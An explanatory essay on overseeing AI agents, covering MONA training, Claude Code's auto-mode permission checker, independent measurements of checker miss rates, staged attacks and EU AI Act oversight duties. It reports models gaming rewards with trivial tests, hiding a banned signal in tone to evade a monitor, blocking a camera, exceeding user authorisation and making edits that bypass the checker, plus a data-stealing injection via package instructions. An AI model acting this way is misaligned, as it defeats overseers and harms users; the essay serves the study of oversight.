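reward(x, y) + γ · (expected later rewards)

whereas with MONA it maximises

reward(x, y) + approval(x, y)

The procedure is as follows:

1. The agent takes a step, such as making a note in the customer's file.
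2. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, scores how useful the step seems for the rest of the task, without seeing how things turn out.
3. Training adjusts the probability of that step using its own score and nothing that happens later.

An agent trained on immediate feedback can still learn long plans, but only when the overseer can see why each step helps. TAMER trained agents this way because trainers already considered an action's future effects when they praised it. MONA does so to stop an agent from setting up its own later rewards.

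Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning with the same feedback in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but nothing checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did poorly on proper hidden tests. MONA produced better programs despite lower measured reward.

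In another experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers made nationality predict the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way never mentioned nationality but learned to convey it through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. With MONA, the model scored about as well as a model could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

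The last setting was a small grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box and finished.

### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players thought was a blunder until it helped win the game. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on existing systems because the dangers were still limited and better monitoring was an easier remedy.

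MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that lists the expected answers to its tests. Composer's broken calls and GPT-4o's flattery also seem to have been rewarded within one response, so MONA would probably not have prevented either. A team can make each step smaller and easier to judge, but that requires more verdicts.

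The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's prediction with an actual result. A fixed copy of the model finished each case, and its reward served as the approval for the rewritten application. The rewritten applications again carried the hidden nationality, because the fixed copy responded to their tone and the model in training learned to exploit this. Even expert forecasts could have this effect if the forecasters noticed the hidden signal and correctly predicted a high reward.

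Rewarding an agent's earlier steps based on later outcomes, such as returned payments, could help correct careless approvals, but it again gives the agent a reason to influence those outcomes. It seems safer to use the outcomes to find bad labels and retrain reviewers than to add them automatically to the agent's reward.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the grid task. The data released with the original experiment confirmed that the agent blocked the camera more often after ordinary training (91.5% of runs) than after MONA (none). But the approval used in MONA came from an exact calculation of what the agent should do, which no real overseer could supply.

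Heath therefore trained simple models to predict whether a step belonged to good behaviour or to the hack, and used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. The best version also produced no hacking, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, versus 99.9% with exact approval. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiment used about a million, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

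## When can a trained checker replace the human reviewer?

In Anthropic's tester study, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and an automatic checker caught 89%. Anthropic also reports that people's rate fell as a session went on, while the checker's stayed the same. A checker doesn't get tired, but it can make the same mistake on every action of the same kind. Whether it can replace a reviewer depends on which mistakes it makes and whether anybody would notice them.

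Checkers differ in where their standards come from. T-Tech's checker and the Atari blocker learned from past human verdicts, so they could pick up unwritten standards, but they needed thousands of labels first. A general-purpose language model with written rules can start without any labels, and a team can change its standards by editing a sentence, but it may miss whatever the rules leave out. A checker for a robot also has to take over and decide when to hand back control, because blocking a movement doesn't help much when the arm is already in trouble.

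### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode, the most widely documented checker in everyday use, relies on written rules. The user's permission rules apply first, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program. Most file reading and most edits inside the project then go ahead without a check. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the checker.

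The checker receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of commands, because they might contain hostile instructions from a web page. Anthropic found that including both made the checker worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's wishes. The checker missed the fewest of these actions when it didn't receive the user's messages either, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

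A fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Overeager actions missed (52 real ones) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

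By default, the checker blocks force-pushes, mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems, sending sensitive data elsewhere and merging code that no person has approved. According to Anthropic's current documentation, users can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the specific action. They can also add limits in conversation, such as "don't push". These limits can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so a guaranteed limit requires a permanent rule.

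After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user can approve a retry of the blocked action. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work.

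When a user approves an action that the checker blocked, the block was probably a mistake, so the logged approval is a useful label. But users get no similar chance to correct the checker when it lets a harmful action through. Retraining a checker only on these approvals would therefore make it steadily more permissive.

### Flagged sessions and staged attacks

Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic reported serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions were from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still opt-in. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

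These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the result so that auto mode has the higher rate. Anthropic doesn't give the actual flagging rates.

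Users also didn't choose their mode at random. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work in which a mistake can cause serious harm, whoever reviews it. But longer sessions give an agent more chances to do damage, which may make the comparison unfair to auto mode. Assigning the mode at random, as T-Tech did in its customer trials, would remove most of these doubts.

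Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Apollo shared some of the attacks that had worked, Anthropic improved the checker, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The checker's miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

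That figure includes attacks Anthropic had already studied, so the attacks Apollo withheld are better evidence. The new checker caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. If the old miss rate on this set was also 12%, the new one would be 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or about 7.8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks, at least ones written by the same testers.

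### What outside researchers found

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates when the user's request leaves the limits unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to maintain computer systems. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of actions that changed something were edits to project files, which never reached the checker. Among the actions it judged, the checker missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different.

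Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, on the same requests. Claude Code's checker let through 54% of the bad actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. But 132 of the 143 bad actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files, and it tried to delete a colleague's files too. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit.

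The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions. The first column of results differs from the figures above because it comes from a second run.

| Checker | Bad actions missed, original request | Bad actions missed, limits stated | Good actions blocked, original request | Good actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
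| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits helped far more than using a stronger model, which didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, and the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage. Misses therefore fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but false rejections on a separate set of 224 good actions rose from 23 to 134.

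The extra sentence helped the agents even more. When they repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no bad actions in 384 attempts. But the limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which users' instructions often aren't. Stating a limit also doesn't ensure that the checker enforces it. In one run, Codex's own checker rated 16 actions as poorly authorised, but Codex still approved them, mostly because it rated the possible damage as small or reversible.

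Leaving out the results of commands can also cause a checker to miss mistakes. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result. When several models were given the same test with the limits stated, checkers missed 60% of bad cancellations without these results and 4% with them. But command results can also contain hostile instructions, so a designer has to weigh the risk of missing mistakes against the risk of exposing the checker to those instructions.

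You can't always tell from a command what it will do. "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a project's settings can make it delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. A language model then reviews a short report of what changed, and the system undoes the changes if the model rejects them.

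The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a harmful tool, and on 102 matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Inside Claude Code, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with auto mode's checker and 6.9% with Caper. Caper also blocked slightly fewer of the harmless tasks (2.0% compared with 3.9%). The exact gap may not carry over to normal use, because the researchers designed the test themselves and ran auto mode's checker on an OpenAI model instead of its usual one. The method also can't undo a bank transfer or an email after a trial run, so it would need a realistic copy of the outside system for those.

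Willison describes an attack that would be hard to recognise in advance. The instructions for a software package tell the agent to download some files before running the tests, and the download program secretly copies out private data. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this, and prefers to limit what an agent can access.

### A checker that takes the controls

The robot-training system *UniIntervene++*, in which people controlled only 0.77% of the training steps, uses a learned agent to decide when to leave the robot's own policy in control and when to call on one of its two automatic helpers. This agent learns the value of each option from

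task reward − cost of using help − cost of the time taken

so calling for help is worthwhile only if it improves the result by more than it costs.

Good help can make it hard to see that the robot no longer needs it. *UniIntervene++* therefore withholds help for short periods. It lengthens these periods after the robot makes good progress several times in a row, and shortens them if the robot strays too far or has to stop for safety. On a ring-moving task, the share of time the robot's own policy was in control rose from 36% to 91%, while its success rate in tests rose from zero to 88%. When the system instead picked the options at random with fixed probabilities, the final success rate was 75%. On towel folding, the corresponding success rates were 85% and 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

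Withholding help carries little risk in a laboratory, where a robot arm may fail an attempt but a person can still stop it. A bank that stopped checking payments to see whether its agent still needed a checker would risk customers' money, so it would have to run such trials in a test copy of its software.

The helpers' corrections are also stored with the human demonstrations, and the robot learns from both. The automatic system therefore provides training labels as well as a safeguard, and the robot can learn any mistakes in those labels.

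### How mistakes pass from reviewer to checker to agent

A checker trained on careless verdicts can meet its target without stopping anything. T-Tech sets its threshold so that operators accepted more than, for example, 90% of the actions the checker would let through. In the earlier log of 10,000 actions, careless reviewers approved 96.9%, so a checker that let every action through, including the 100 harmful ones, would meet that target.

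The checker might still learn to give harmful actions lower scores, because the reviewers approved 86% of them compared with 97% of safe ones. If the reviewers' lapses were random, then with enough data a stricter threshold could help separate harmful actions from safe ones. But if the reviewers never opened scripts, the checker would learn to treat scripts as safe.

*Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that adjusts a coding agent's freedom based on its user's past decisions. In a test with a simulated user who had a 95% approval rate, the system relaxed the review of low-risk plans unless there were signs of serious risk. This makes sense if the user was satisfied with the agent's work, but a user who had stopped reading the plans could have the same approval rate.

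Even with written rules, one careless approval can affect later decisions in the same session. Anthropic found that auto mode's checker sometimes treated a single earlier approval as permission for a similar action.

Using a checker's verdicts as rewards adds another risk. If the checker catches 89% of bad actions and blocks 0.4% of good ones, the average reward for good actions exceeds that for bad ones by 2(0.89 − 0.004), or 1.77. The difference was 0.21 for Anthropic's testers. The checker looks like a much better source of rewards, even allowing for its two rates coming from different tests.

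But averages don't show which bad actions the checker misses, and training can lead the agent towards those actions. A checker that reads only the text of "make clean" gives the same reward whether the command deletes temporary files or source code. The checker also can't penalize edits that never reach it. In the test by Ji and colleagues, agents made such edits when the usual command was missing, even though they hadn't been trained to avoid the checker. Rewarding agents for avoiding blocks could make these edits more common.

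A team can reduce the risk by keeping its blocking checker's verdicts out of the reward, so that the agent doesn't train directly against that checker. This protection is incomplete, because a second checker that supplies the rewards may miss the same errors.

### What people still need to label

Measuring how often a checker misses harmful actions takes more human work than running the checker. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. A team would need about 385 harmful actions to measure a miss rate near 10% to within three percentage points. If 1% of actions are harmful, finding that many in a random sample would take about 38,500 reviews, or 214 hours at 20 seconds each, even if the reviewers caught every harmful action.

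Staged attacks supply harmful cases much faster, but only the kinds somebody has thought of. A team therefore still needs attentive people to judge fresh random samples of the actions its checker allows. This sampling should continue after launch, because the agent, its tools and the users' requests all change.

People also have to decide how cautious the checker should be. At Anthropic's rates, auto mode's first stage alone would miss about 7 of 100 harmful actions and block about 840 of 9,900 safe ones. With both stages, it would miss 17 harmful actions and block about 40 safe ones. Using only the first stage would therefore stop about ten more harmful actions, with nearly 80 more needless blocks for each one stopped. That might be too many for a programmer but acceptable for large payments.

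New kinds of action need human judgement before anyone can write a rule about them. In March 2026, auto mode had more than twenty block rules, and the current documentation lists more than 40 kinds of blocked action. One recent addition covers links to public sharing sites when the web address contains private content. A checker trained on older verdicts might have no examples of such links.

A reviewer's time is also well spent on actions where the checker's verdict changes from one run to the next. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 bad actions in three runs. A team could run its checker twice and send a person the actions that get different verdicts. That person would still need to review a random sample of the other actions to find the mistakes the checker makes every time.

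### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In proportion to the risk, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

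The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so it doesn't rule out automatic checkers. But a company that relied on reviewers who approve everything would have a weak claim to effective oversight, since the law mentions the tendency that makes such approvals unreliable. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

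These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing association. An agent that assesses loan applicants would probably count as high-risk, but an ordinary coding assistant or refund agent usually would not.

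### Should a person still approve each action?

The case for letting a checker decide is strongest for routine work whose effects are easy to undo. People who see dozens of prompts catch few dangerous commands. Many turn the prompts off, and without a checker, their agents' commands often get no review at all. A checker also saves time. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

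One objection is that a checker can't be accountable for its decisions. If it allows a wrong payment, the bank still has to explain who decided to rely on it and on what evidence. As the Gusto engineer puts it, "you're still responsible for what happens." Having a named person approve the payment improves accountability if they examined it, but hardly does if they clicked without reading the request. The scheme that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks would at least make the move away from human approval visible, by putting agents that act without approval at the time in a separate tier. In that tier, software must block anything outside agreed limits and a person is told afterwards.

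Reviewers replaced by a trained checker may also lose the skill they need to take over when it fails. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators lose abilities they no longer use, and that an automated plant leaves them with the most difficult situations. A person who sees an agent's work only after the checker has blocked it three times in a row is in a similar position. It isn't clear how quickly people who review agents lose their skill, though clicking through prompts without reading them probably does little to maintain it either.

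Losing careful verdicts harms the training data more than losing routine ones. An agent learns very little from thousands of reflexive approvals, so replacing them with a few hundred careful reviews could improve the data. But if a company removes the approval prompts and doesn't pay for those reviews, it also loses the occasional careful rejection.

These objections are good reasons to keep people involved, but not to make a person approve every action. The customers in Vorwerck's article keep human review for similar kinds of actions. The Gusto engineer checks each action on live infrastructure by hand. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, personally reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its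 product, but it also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A bank could let a trained checker review an agent's look-ups and drafts while people approve payments to new accounts. If random samples showed that the checker was missing too many mistakes, the bank could return to manual approval, provided it still had enough people who knew how to judge a payment.
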